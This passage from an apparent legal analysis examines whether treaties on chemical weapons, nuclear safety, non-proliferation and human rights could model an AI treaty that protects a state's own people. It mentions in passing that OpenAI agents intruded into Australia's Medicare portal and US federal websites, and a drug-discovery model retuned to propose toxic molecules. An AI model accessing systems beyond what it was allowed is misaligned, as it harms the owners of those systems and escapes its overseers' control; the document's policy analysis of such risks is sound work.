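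The three justices have the stronger argument on the text. A definition that includes "any chemical" capable of causing harm is broad, but that does not make it ambiguous. The majority's caution had a practical advantage, because it left the statute available against terrorists and let the Court avoid ruling on the treaty power.

*Bond* gives little guidance on the convention itself. Roberts saw no reason to think that the countries that ratified it were interested in an ordinary assault, but he added that the Court did not need to interpret its scope. He noted that Article VII lets each party act "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Even if the convention requires the United States to punish people like Bond, Pennsylvania's criminal law can meet much of that obligation. The case also concerned a private crime, so it does not loosen the ban on a government's use of chemicals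 against its citizens.

The concurring opinions could matter more for an AI treaty. Thomas's view of the treaty power under the U.S. Constitution resembles the narrow reading of treaties, and it might mean that a promise to protect Americans from a purely domestic AI system exceeds that power. The effect on companies would probably be modest, because Congress can use its power over interstate commerce to regulate a business that sells AI services across the country, with or without a treaty. The government could not rely on the commerce power against Bond because it had given up that argument in the trial court.

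### AI developers and the chemical weapons ban

A group of 15 experts spent 2025 studying AI for the OPCW, which published their findings in March as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report describes a well-known experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model so that it proposed toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The model generated tens of thousands, some related to known chemical warfare agents. The group also worried about AI systems connected to automated laboratories, where a customer could order a synthesis remotely without ever handling the ingredients.

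The group proposed that the OPCW use persuasion with AI companies. The OPCW should keep a list of vendors whose software plans chemical syntheses, make them aware of the risks and build partnerships with developers. Vendors might check who their users are, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals and test models for dangerous abilities before release. The group also wants a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse. At the OPCW's Executive Council that month, Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*, welcomed the report and a new post of AI Advisor.

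Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, points out that the OPCW cannot make a developer in San Francisco submit its model evaluations or disclose the results of internal tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised jobs for specialists in chemical risks, but those specialists will answer to the companies.

Any duty on a company therefore comes through the state's own law. Article I forbids states to assist anyone "in any way" in making chemical weapons, and Article VII requires the United States to prohibit companies from doing the same. If an American company knowingly built a model to design nerve agents for a terrorist group, the United States would need a law against it, and the statute from Bond's case already covers assistance. The harder case is a general-purpose model that gives a user the missing step in a synthesis without the company's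 knowledge. The model is not a toxic chemical, a munition or equipment specifically designed for using one, so it is not a chemical weapon. The company has not knowingly assisted anyone, and a government that left such models unregulated would not obviously have breached Article VII.

Article VI gives a critic of that government a stronger basis for criticism. According to VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, the article requires parties to take the measures necessary to ensure that anyone within their territory or under their control develops, produces or uses toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes. If a court read "ensure" as the Seabed Disputes Chamber did, measures that were adequate in 1997 might no longer be enough once software could replace much of a chemist's expertise. This argument is reasonable but untested, and it would still let each government choose whether to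 require developers to hand over their evaluations or, for example, rely on controlling the sale of ingredients.

International oversight of private companies is possible. OPCW inspectors, for example, enter privately owned chemical plants because the convention requires each party to declare certain plants and open them to inspection. The convention has no such requirement for AI models, so the parties would have to agree on one before the OPCW had a right to see a developer's test results.

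## The Convention on Nuclear Safety: a treaty about each state's own operators

The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 requires each state to regulate the nuclear power plants under its jurisdiction, including those that private companies run. It is a better model for an AI safety treaty than a weapons ban is, because an AI safety treaty would also have to deal with accidents in a lawful and profitable industry.

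Governments negotiated the convention after the 1986 disaster at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Fallout spread over much of Europe, and the disaster revealed that the safety authorities had not upheld important standards, as Hibbs (2015) recounts in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*. Other governments could not supervise Soviet reactors themselves, so the most they could do was get every country with reactors to promise to supervise its own. By April 2026, 97 states and Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, were parties to the convention. Iran, the only country using nuclear power plants that was not a party when Hibbs wrote, still had not joined.

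### One reactor, one set of neighbours

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), for which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides the secretariat, sets out what a government must do. Article 7 requires each party to have national safety rules, a licensing system, inspections, and enforcement that includes suspending or revoking licences. Each party must also prohibit anyone from running a plant without a licence. Article 8 requires a regulator with enough authority, expertise, money and staff, effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Article 9 gives the licence holder "prime responsibility" for safety and requires the state to take appropriate steps to ensure that the holder meets it.

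Article 1 gives the aim as protecting "individuals, society and the environment" from radiation. It doesn't specify the individuals' nationality, and it hardly needs to. If an inspector makes an operator replace a faulty cooling pump, the new pump protects everyone who lives downwind, so a government could not comply for the benefit of foreigners alone.

Where the convention mentions people, it includes those in the state's own territory. Article 15 limits the radiation dose of workers and the public and adds that "no individual" may receive more than the national limit. Article 16 requires a party to give emergency information to "its own population" as well as to the authorities of nearby states.

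The preamble, however, mentions that accidents may have "transboundary impacts". A similar line in an AI treaty would not be enough by itself to show that clause B, the sample duty to "protect persons", covers only people abroad. The nuclear convention shows that states can worry about harm across borders and still agree to prevent it through duties that protect people near the plant first.

The convention also avoids the problem of attribution, because it requires the state itself to license, inspect and enforce. Article 7 specifies these regulatory steps, so a government that argued that warning the public is protection enough, as it could under Clause B, would fail.

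### A licence for OpenAI

To copy this design, negotiators would first have to decide what needs a licence. A nuclear power plant is easy to identify. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the development of the largest models, which depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). ControlAI, a campaign group, wants independent national regulators to license companies whose models exceed set levels of computing power and general ability.

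The timing of the licence matters just as much. A nuclear regulator may license siting, design, construction and operation, so its control starts long before the plant sells electricity. An AI licence that applied only to public release would not have covered the agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, because OpenAI was using it internally. A licence modelled on the nuclear one would also cover training and internal use.

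Testing alone would not amount to licensing. A US proposal discussed by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) would make evaluations by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, mandatory before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Under a rule like Article 7, the developer would have to wait for permission. A rule like Article 8 would raise another difficulty, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry.

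Each party would then have to report on how it had carried out these duties. France's latest nuclear report covers its implementation of the convention, recent key events and the challenges of the next three years, according to ASNR's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a notice from the French regulator. An American report on AI might have to cover the following:

| Nuclear duty | What the United States would report about AI |
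|---|---|
| Article 7: licensing and enforcement | Which developers need a licence, and when the regulator has refused or suspended one |
| Article 8: independent regulator | Its budget, its technical staff and its distance from agencies that promote AI |
| Article 14: safety assessments | Tests before training, internal use and release, and what the regulator did with the results |
| Article 16: emergency plans | How the government would warn Americans and foreign authorities about an agent out of control |
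| Article 19: incident reports | When OpenAI told the regulator about the Medicare intrusion and the incidents on US federal websites |

The report could also describe audits of a developer's safety culture, meaning how seriously its managers and staff take safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) traces the concept of safety culture to the nuclear industry and notes that researchers want such audits to become common practice for AI. Incident reports might be harder to specify. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

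*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds those on domestic safety regulation quite optimistic, though they tend to recommend adapting the nuclear model rather than copying it. One adaptation that matters for people at home concerns location. The convention covers each state's plants "under its jurisdiction", and this wording has caused a dispute even though a plant cannot move. Russia occupies Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant and has tried to report on it as its own. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejects this and maintains that only Ukraine is entitled to report, although the occupation prevents Ukraine's regulator from doing its job there. With AI, the question could arise in peacetime, because an American company can run its model in a data centre in another country.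 An AI treaty would therefore need to specify which state must license the model.

Second, regulating the activity protects people at home only from activities above the threshold for needing a licence. If the treaty covered only the largest models, a small program that wrongly cut off welfare payments in one American state would fall outside it, however many citizens it harmed. For that kind of harm, licensing does not avoid the question of whom the treaty protects.

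### 5,481 questions and no sanctions

The parties check one another's performance at review meetings, which they must hold at least every three years. Before the April 2026 meeting, they submitted national reports and then sent each other written questions. They discussed the reports in seven groups, each with some countries that have large nuclear programmes and some that have none. A party can ask another about a plant without showing that it has suffered harm. In that limited sense, every party has standing to raise the safety of another state's own population.

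The *Summary Report* of that meeting (Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 2026) records that the parties asked 5,481 written questions and received answers to all but 79. But 13 parties submitted no report, 11 submitted theirs late and 33 asked no questions. The 13 missing reports are less serious because none of those parties has a nuclear power plant. It is more worrying that China reported late and that Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, did not answer the written questions it received.

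The public sees only part of this process, because Article 27 makes the debates confidential and a party can object to the IAEA's publishing its national report. The regulated industry may also help write the report. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) lists the US regulator and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, as its preparers. If an association of AI companies helped write the American report under an AI treaty, foreign reviewers would have good reason to ask for independent evidence.

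Peer review failed in Japan's case. In 2010 the Japanese government reported that it had "ensured implementation" of the convention. The following March, an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and more than 160,000 people fled nearby towns, according to The Japan Times (2015). In Hibbs's view, Japan had not been following the convention's rules on an independent regulator and safe siting. If he is right, Japan's breach of the convention mainly harmed its own people.

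The convention gave the other parties no means to compel Japan to comply. If states disagree about how to interpret or apply the convention, Article 29 only requires them to consult at a meeting of the parties. The convention provides for no court or penalties, and it gives residents no way to file a complaint. Japan's duty toward the people around Fukushima was binding, but they could not enforce it through the treaty.

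### The amendment that failed

After Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed compulsory IAEA safety standards and peer reviews. Hibbs recounts that China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower change, an addition to Article 18 on design and construction. The proposed text, reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), would have required plants to be designed and built with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one happened, "avoiding releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". The same aims would have been used to identify and make suitable improvements at existing plants.

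The dispute was mostly about those existing plants. Many European governments already made owners keep upgrading their reactors. The United States had relied more on cheaper measures that avoided major design changes, and American experts acknowledged that many older plants might have to close if the convention required extensive rebuilding. Russia and Canada also signalled opposition before the conference, according to Dahl's Reuters report, *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*.

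On 9 February 2015 the parties gave up on the amendment and unanimously adopted a declaration instead. The IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) contains three principles to guide the parties "as appropriate". New plants should meet aims similar to the Swiss ones. Governments should have existing plants assessed regularly for safety and ensure that "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements follow in good time. National rules should take the IAEA's standards into account. The parties agreed to cover these principles in their national reports, and in 2026 they noted that the reports were still in line with them.

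The declaration is not legally binding. It also added little for older plants, because Article 6 already required all "reasonably practicable" improvements to plants that existed when a state joined, and Article 14 already required assessments throughout a plant's life. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, as saying the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved".

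Defenders of the softer approach argue that some countries with nuclear power would refuse to join a binding treaty with specific technical requirements. Wanner accepted part of this argument. World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* quotes him as acknowledging that too many countries "would have been unable to ratify the amendment for domestic reasons". The convention's preamble calls it an "incentive Convention", committed to principles rather than detailed standards. Nearly every country with a reactor has joined. Broad membership matters for domestic safety because a strict treaty does not protect people living near a reactor in a country that stays out.

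This defence is stronger for 1994 than for 2015. Under Article 32, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so the United States could have stayed in the original convention while Europe took on stricter duties. The conference president, Rafael Grossi, wanted to avoid a "two tiered" system. His concern was reasonable, but a split might still have given people in the stricter countries a firmer legal promise without taking anything away from Americans.

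AI negotiators could face the same choice over systems that companies already run. The United States might accept a duty to license future models but reject a treaty that also required OpenAI to rebuild or withdraw current ones. Hibbs concludes that the nuclear convention may have raised safety standards, but nobody can measure by how much. The convention's record is therefore better evidence that states will accept inward-looking duties than that peer review makes them perform those duties well.

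### Inspections that five states only volunteer for

The Convention on Nuclear Safety gives the United States and Slovakia the same licensing duties, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, treats states unequally. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* quotes Article III, which requires each party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and other IAEA checks that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. According to the IAEA, safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, so they cover private companies' material.

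The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such duty. Instead, they voluntarily offer facilities of their choice for safeguards. ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page from the British nuclear regulator, explains that they did this to calm fears that safeguards would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Hiroshima for Peace reports that the US offer makes all civilian facilities eligible for safeguards, and that the British offer excludes only material with a national security role.

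This arrangement has some logic, because inspectors are looking for secret routes to a bomb and these five states already have bombs openly. The same logic would not apply to AI accidents. If the United States and China were exempt because they have the leading developers, inspectors would have a right to visit countries with less capable systems but would need an invitation to see the most dangerous ones.

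The effect on Americans would depend on what the exemption covered. If it covered only international inspections, the United States would still owe its own population a duty to license and supervise OpenAI. Other governments would have to trust its assurance that it was doing so, as they trusted Japan's in 2010. If the exemption also covered the licensing duty, the treaty would no longer require the United States to regulate the company, and Americans and Australians would both lose that protection, even if the treaty promised to protect "individuals" everywhere.

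A voluntary offer could restore some of the checks, but a national security exclusion would probably remove more from inspection than it does in the nuclear case, because a company can supply the same model to an office and an army, whereas a power station and a weapons plant are separate places. Other countries would also have reason to resist the exemption. Hatz notes that plans built around a club of technologically advanced states risk deepening global inequality, a criticism also made of the nuclear system. A French AI company that had to open its laboratory to inspectors would ask why its American competitor did not have to, and its government could make equal inspections a condition of joining.

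## Human rights treaties: duties owed first to people at home

The people around Fukushima could not use the Convention on Nuclear Safety against their own government. Human rights treaties exist largely for such claims, and most states that might join an AI treaty are already parties to at least one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. If this is right, it matters much less that an AI treaty does not mention a state's own people or its domestic developers.

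### Everyone in the country, citizen or not

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 is the main global treaty on rights such as life, liberty and privacy, and has more than 170 parties. Under Article 2(1), each party must respect and ensure these rights for "all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 similarly covers "everyone within their jurisdiction". Neither clause mentions citizenship, so an Australian student in San Francisco has the same claim on the United States under the Covenant as her American neighbour. Citizens still benefit most because they make up most of a country's population.

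The Covenant mentions nationality where a right is meant to depend on it. Article 25 gives the vote to "every citizen", and Article 13's safeguards against expulsion apply to aliens.

A lawyer who prefers the narrow reading of clause B, the sample duty to "protect persons from dangerous AI systems", could point out that the Covenant mentions people within a state's territory and clause B does not. But the drafters added those words to limit the duty toward people abroad, not to bring citizens in. The United States proposed "within its territory" in 1950, and its delegate, Eleanor Roosevelt, explained that it did not want to have to legislate for people in occupied countries such as Germany and Japan. The drafters all took for granted that "all individuals" included people at home.

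The argument over whether the Covenant protects people abroad has continued ever since. The United States maintains that it protects only people who are both on a state's territory and under its jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice rejected that reading in 2004, in its opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, went further in *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. In its view, a state must also make sure that companies based on its territory respect the right to life of people elsewhere, if the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. That would cover a person in Perth if a San Francisco company's model endangered their life. The Committee's comments carry weight but do not bind the parties, and the United States does not accept that its duties extend that far.

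### How the duty came to cover private conduct

Human rights treaties bind states, not companies. Druzin and colleagues accept this and note that the UN's principles on business and human rights leave companies legally free to decide how far to follow them. A human rights treaty can constrain a developer only through the state's duty to protect people from harm by others.

The classic statement of that duty is in *Velásquez Rodríguez* (1988), where the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Honduras responsible for the disappearance of Manfredo Velásquez, a Honduran student seized by armed men in Tegucigalpa in 1981. The Court found that the kidnappers were acting under cover of public authority, but added that Honduras would have been responsible even without that finding, because its authorities had not seriously investigated. A private act can put a state in breach, the Court explained,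 "not because of the act itself, but because of the lack of due diligence" in preventing it or responding to it. The Seabed Disputes Chamber later applied the same distinction to mining companies.

Ten years later, in *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the European Convention, decided how much a government must know about a threat before it has a duty to act. Paul Paget-Lewis, a London teacher, had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. Over the following year someone vandalised the family's home, and Paget-Lewis allegedly told education officials that he might "do a sort of Hungerford", a reference to a recent mass shooting. In March 1988 he shot Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father, Ali. The court held that a state is in breach if its authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of identified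 people and did not take reasonable steps within their powers. It rejected the British government's argument that a breach requires gross negligence, but it also ruled out any "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the police.

The Osmans lost because a psychiatrist had seen Paget-Lewis three times and found no mental illness, nothing linked him to the vandalism, and the threat seemed aimed at a deputy headmaster. The case shows how much a claimant needs to prove when the danger depends on what another person may decide to do, although it is often cited as the source of a broad duty.

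A state's responsibility is easier to judge when the danger comes from a particular site. In 1991 experts warned the authorities in Istanbul that a rubbish tip at Ümraniye had no means of preventing a methane explosion. A district mayor asked a court to close the tip temporarily, but the city council opposed him. In April 1993 the methane exploded and caused a landslide that killed nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who lived beside the tip in a house he had built illegally. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life, because the authorities knew of a real and immediate risk to people living nearby and could have afforded a gas-extraction system. The Court found a further violation because a criminal court had given two mayors suspended fines of about 10 euros each.

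The judgment gives governments two duties. They must act on a known danger, as in *Osman*, though here the danger was to a neighbourhood rather than to named individuals. They must also have rules on the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities, even before anyone knows of a particular danger. A public authority ran the tip, but the judges applied the second duty to any activity, "whether public or not".

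In January 2025, the Court found in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* that Italy had failed to protect the lives of residents around Naples from private polluters. Businesses and criminal groups had dumped, buried and burned toxic waste there for decades. The Court did not require residents to prove that the pollution had caused their particular illnesses.

General Comment 36 applies much the same approach to the Covenant. States must take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats from private persons and companies, without taking on disproportionate burdens, and may be in breach even if nobody dies. The Committee also wants contingency plans for "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services", the closest the comment comes to addressing a runaway AI agent. The comment also covers autonomous weapons in peacetime, so the Covenant still applies to a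 police drone that a protocol on war would not cover. Article 2(2) of the Covenant, quoted by the Danish Institute for Human Rights, requires parties to pass laws or take other steps wherever their existing law does not already secure the rights.

### A government that knew

Suppose a company in Leeds sells private clinics an AI system that sets the doses of intravenous drugs. A government laboratory tests the system and warns the health ministry that its doses sometimes exceed the safe maximum for children. The ministry files the report and does nothing. Eight months later, a child at one of the clinics dies of an overdose. Her parents sue in the British courts, lose, and take the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

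The first step is easy because the child was in the United Kingdom and so within its jurisdiction. Her parents would not need to attribute the company's conduct to the state, because their complaint is about the ministry.

They would then need to show that the ministry knew of the risk. The laboratory's warning would be evidence of this, as the 1991 report on the tip was. If the ministry replied that its own experts disagreed about the tests, it would be in a better position than the Istanbul authorities, who tried and failed to have that report set aside. But it would still have to show that it had looked into the disagreement.

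The risk must also be real and immediate. The danger was present every time someone used the system, and the child belonged to the small group of children whom these clinics treated with it. Nobody could have named her in advance, but the experts in Istanbul could not have named the people whom the landslide would bury either.

The ministry could have suspended sales or required the clinics to have a nurse check each dose, and neither would have cost much. Warning parents might not have been enough. In the Istanbul case, the judges doubted that informing the residents would have excused the authorities unless they had also taken practical measures to reduce the danger.

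Finally, the parents would have to connect the inaction to the death, which is easy here because a dose limit would probably have prevented it. This claim should succeed, and it probably would even if the ministry had never tested the system but had allowed companies to sell AI dosing systems without any rules, because the duty to regulate dangerous activities applies even without a warning.

No court has yet decided a case like this. Siskova and Medvedieva (2026) note that the Strasbourg court has dealt with digital technologies in privacy cases but has not yet had the chance to analyse AI's direct effects on human rights. Still, the ordinary law on dangerous products and activities seems sufficient for the dosing system, and the product being AI would make little difference.

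The 2026 incidents with OpenAI's agents would be much harder to bring under these treaties. Nobody was in mortal danger, and it is hard to say whose rights the agents violated, since a government's server has no human rights. The same problem arises under the Council of Europe's AI convention, and under Clause B if "persons" means human beings. Negotiators could write an AI treaty that covers attacks on public systems, but human rights law would not help them do so.

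### Uncertain odds, many causes and deference

The claim weakens as the danger becomes less certain. Suppose the same laboratory reports that a general-purpose model might help a terrorist make a pathogen, but its experts disagree about how much more the model would help than a textbook. If the government leaves the model on sale, a claimant would find it harder to show that the government failed to respond to a real and immediate risk, and to identify who faced that risk.

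Druzin and colleagues try to solve this problem with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is serious and irreversible. They argue that the *Osman* test suits the police, while courts and treaty bodies have moved toward a broader duty for grave threats to society at large. General Comment 36 drops the requirement of immediacy and endorses precaution on climate and the environment. The Inter-American Court did the same in a 2017 opinion. The European cases on dangerous activities also include one about a reservoir near people's homes.

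The argument is strongest on the duty to investigate. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), which concerned a gold mine that used cyanide, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation partly because Romania had not properly assessed the risks or informed the public. A government that has never examined whether a model could help make a pathogen would have a similar problem. A government that ignored its own testers would also find that decision hard to defend.

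The argument is much weaker as a basis for banning or pausing AI development. The Human Rights Committee's wording on precaution is mild. It says states should "pay due regard" to it, in a passage about the environment. The risks at the tip and the reservoir were only partly uncertain, because engineers understand methane and floods, and the only unknown was when the disaster would come. Experts disagree about whether a future AI system could cause a disaster at all.

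Not all the precedents help. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), Torres Strait Islanders complained to the Human Rights Committee about rising seas. Druzin and colleagues correctly cite it as a case where the Committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away, but the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. The Islanders won on their rights to home, family life and culture. In *Balmer-Schafroth* (1997), people living near a Swiss nuclear power station challenged the renewal of its licence and failed to show that they faced a specific and imminent danger. That case was about access to a court, not the right to life, but a government would surely rely on it against people living near a data centre.

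Causation is another obstacle. If a terrorist used the model, a university course and stolen equipment, the victims' families would have to show that regulating the model could have made a difference, though not that the model was the only cause. If several foreign models offered the same help, the government could argue that restricting the one the terrorist used would have changed nothing.

Courts also defer to governments on difficult social and technical questions. In the Istanbul case the judges accepted that they should not replace the authorities' policies with their own. A government could defend light regulation of AI by pointing to medical and economic benefits that strict rules would delay. The American law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote and answer, argues that those benefits are certain and the existential risks are not. A court could find that a minister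 reasonably held this view without agreeing with it. Deference would not have protected the ministry in Leeds, because nobody had made a policy choice to let the system overdose children.

| What the government faced | Would a claim at home succeed? |
|---|---|
| A dosing system that its own tests had shown to be dangerous | Probably |
| AI dosing systems on sale without any safety rules | Probably, if someone is seriously harmed |
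| A model that may help a terrorist, which nobody has assessed | Perhaps, for the failure to assess it |
| The same model, which the government assessed and left on sale because experts disagreed | Probably not |
| A possible future system that some experts think could end humanity | Probably not, if the aim is to force a ban |

### What the climate cases change

Climate change is the closest test case for a danger that threatens everyone and comes largely from private activity. No single factory or car causes a heatwave, and every government can say that its country's emissions are a small share of the total.

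In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that Switzerland was doing too little about the heat that endangered them. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights agreed by 16 votes to 1. It relied on the right to private and family life and did not decide whether the right to life applied. Switzerland had missed its 2020 emissions target and had not set a national limit on future emissions, whether by a carbon budget or otherwise. The judges left it a wide choice of methods but much less freedom over the goal. On causation, they required only that reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not proof that the harm would otherwise have been avoided.

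That last point would help the families in the pathogen case, and so would the refusal to let a state excuse itself by pointing to everyone else's contribution. But the judges relied on two things that AI claimants lack. One was a scientific consensus, assembled over decades by the UN's climate panel, whereas Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no such consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. The other was a set of targets that states, including Switzerland, had accepted under the Paris Agreement. A judge deciding whether a government had done too little about AI would have no comparable standard to apply.

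It is also unclear who could bring the case. The judges rejected the complaints of four individual women, who had not shown that climate change affected them intensely enough. They let the association sue because of the special features of climate change, and they might not do the same for an association of people worried about AI.

On the same day, the Grand Chamber dismissed *Duarte Agostinho*, in which six young people in Portugal sued Portugal and 32 other states over their emissions. The applicants were within Portugal's jurisdiction but had not gone through its courts first. The court held that being affected by the other states' emissions did not bring them within those states' jurisdiction. The judges feared that ruling otherwise would give states duties to people almost anywhere in the world.

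So if a French company's model harmed people in Lyon and Lisbon, only the victims in Lyon could expect to hold France responsible under the European Convention for failing to regulate the model. This is the reverse of the environmental warfare convention. The Inter-American Court agrees with the European Court about people at home, but in its 2017 opinion it accepted that a state can also owe human rights duties to people abroad who are harmed by activities on its territory.

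In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice found that states have duties under the climate treaties, human rights law and the customary rule on harm abroad. A state can be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The Court distinguished responsibility for that failure from responsibility for the emissions themselves. The Inter-American Court had made a similar distinction in a kidnapping case.

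The opinion is not binding, and a court might confine it to the climate, a single system that all countries share. But its reasoning on private actors is general enough to use elsewhere, because due diligence has never depended on what the private actor emits. The standard is again harder to transfer, because the judges could draw on climate treaties and climate science to set it, and no AI treaty in force yet could serve as a comparable basis.

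### The United States and China

The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with several reservations, including one that let it keep the death penalty for crimes committed by minors. None of these reservations removes the duty to protect life from private threats. But the Senate also declared that Articles 1 to 27 were not self-executing, so American courts do not apply them without further legislation. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court relied on that declaration when it held that the Covenant did not itself create obligations enforceable in the federal courts.

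The declaration does not cancel the duty between states. American law generally does not give the same protection, though in principle it could. The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney* (1989) that the Constitution does not normally require the government to protect people from private violence. If the dosing system had killed a child in Ohio, her parents could sue the company under state law, but they would struggle to sue the government for failing to regulate it.

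International complaints would not help them much more. The United States has not accepted the procedure under which individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. Jessica Lenahan instead went to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Her estranged husband had abducted their three daughters in Colorado in 1999, the police did not enforce her restraining order, and the girls were later found dead in his truck. She lost in the Supreme Court, but in 2011 the Commission found that the United States had failed to protect the girls. The US government does not regard the Commission's findings as binding.

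Article 41 also lets one government complain to the Committee about another, if both have accepted the procedure. The complaining government does not need to show that its own nationals have suffered. The United States and Australia have both accepted the procedure, so Australia could complain about how the United States protects Americans from AI. The Committee could only try to broker a settlement, and no state has used the procedure.

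China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The Covenant therefore does not cover a developer in Shenzhen, but it does cover one in Hong Kong, where it continued to apply after Britain handed over the territory in 1997. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state, regardless of which treaties it has ratified. Their argument is sound for arbitrary killing by the state, but it is much less certain that custom includes a detailed duty to regulate private companies. A resident of Shenzhen could not take that question to an international court.

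### Whether this fills the gap

In September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, warned that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he asked the countries that host AI development to agree on what the technology should never be allowed to do. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026) reports that he also wanted independent checks. His appeal is consistent with the view that states already have duties under human rights law, but his request for agreed limits suggests that existing law has not set them.

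Druzin and colleagues argue that states must regulate, but they too leave open what form the regulation should take and invite others to work it out. A government could accept their argument and still maintain that its current testing programme is enough. Human rights law therefore settles who is protected at home, and it reaches private developers, but it specifies little about the tests, licences or limits that a government must impose on developers before anyone is hurt.

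The Covenant could do more as an aid to reading an AI treaty, because an interpreter must consider other relevant rules that apply between the parties. If every party to the AI treaty had also ratified the Covenant, a court would have a good reason to read "protect persons" in clause B as including people at home, since the parties already had a duty to protect those people's lives. If China joined the AI treaty, the argument would be weaker, because the Covenant does not apply between China and the others, and lawyers would have to rely on customary law instead.

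An AI treaty could also support a human rights claim. The European Court of Human Rights used the commitments that states had made under the Paris Agreement to judge whether Switzerland had done enough to protect its own residents, even though the agreement gives those residents no right to sue. Similarly, if an AI treaty required testing before release, the parents in Leeds could cite it against the ministry even if its text never mentioned British children.

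## The Genocide Convention: who may complain when the victims are a state's own people

A government can break a promise to protect its own population without harming any other state. If an AI treaty had bound the British government in the dosing system example, the government would have breached it by ignoring the laboratory's warning, but neither France nor Australia would have suffered an injury to complain about.

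The International Court of Justice has dealt with this problem most fully under the Genocide Convention of 1948, which has 154 parties. The parties must prevent and punish killing and certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The convention does not limit these duties by the victims' citizenship.

### Injured states and other complainants

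Under Article 42 of the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on state responsibility, a state is injured when another state breaks a duty owed to it individually. If the duty is owed to a group of states, a member is injured when the breach specially affects it, and every member is injured when the breach radically changes the position of them all. The Commission had disarmament treaties in mind for this last case, because each party to such a treaty limits its weapons only as long as the others do. An injured state can claim compensation for its own loss.

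Article 48 lets other states complain too, if the duty protects a collective interest of a group they belong to or is owed to the international community as a whole. They can demand that the breach stop, ask for guarantees against a repeat, and claim reparation for the victims but not for themselves.

If an AI treaty covered the 2026 incidents, Australia could complain under Article 42 about the one involving its Medicare portal, but a foreign state could complain about the one involving the US Census Bureau only under Article 48.

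### How the Court came to accept such claims

In 1966 the Court dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought against South Africa, which was imposing apartheid on South West Africa, now Namibia. It held that the two countries had no legal right or interest of their own in the matter. Xue (2022) recalls in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Xue* that UN members severely criticised the decision.

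The Court began to change its position in 1970, in *Barcelona Traction*. Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in an electricity company that a Spanish court had declared bankrupt. Belgium lost because the company was Canadian, so the claim belonged to Canada. But the judges added that states owe some duties to the international community as a whole, and that all states have a legal interest in seeing them met. Their examples included the bans on genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. The passage did not affect the result, and the Court did not specify whether any state could sue over such a duty.

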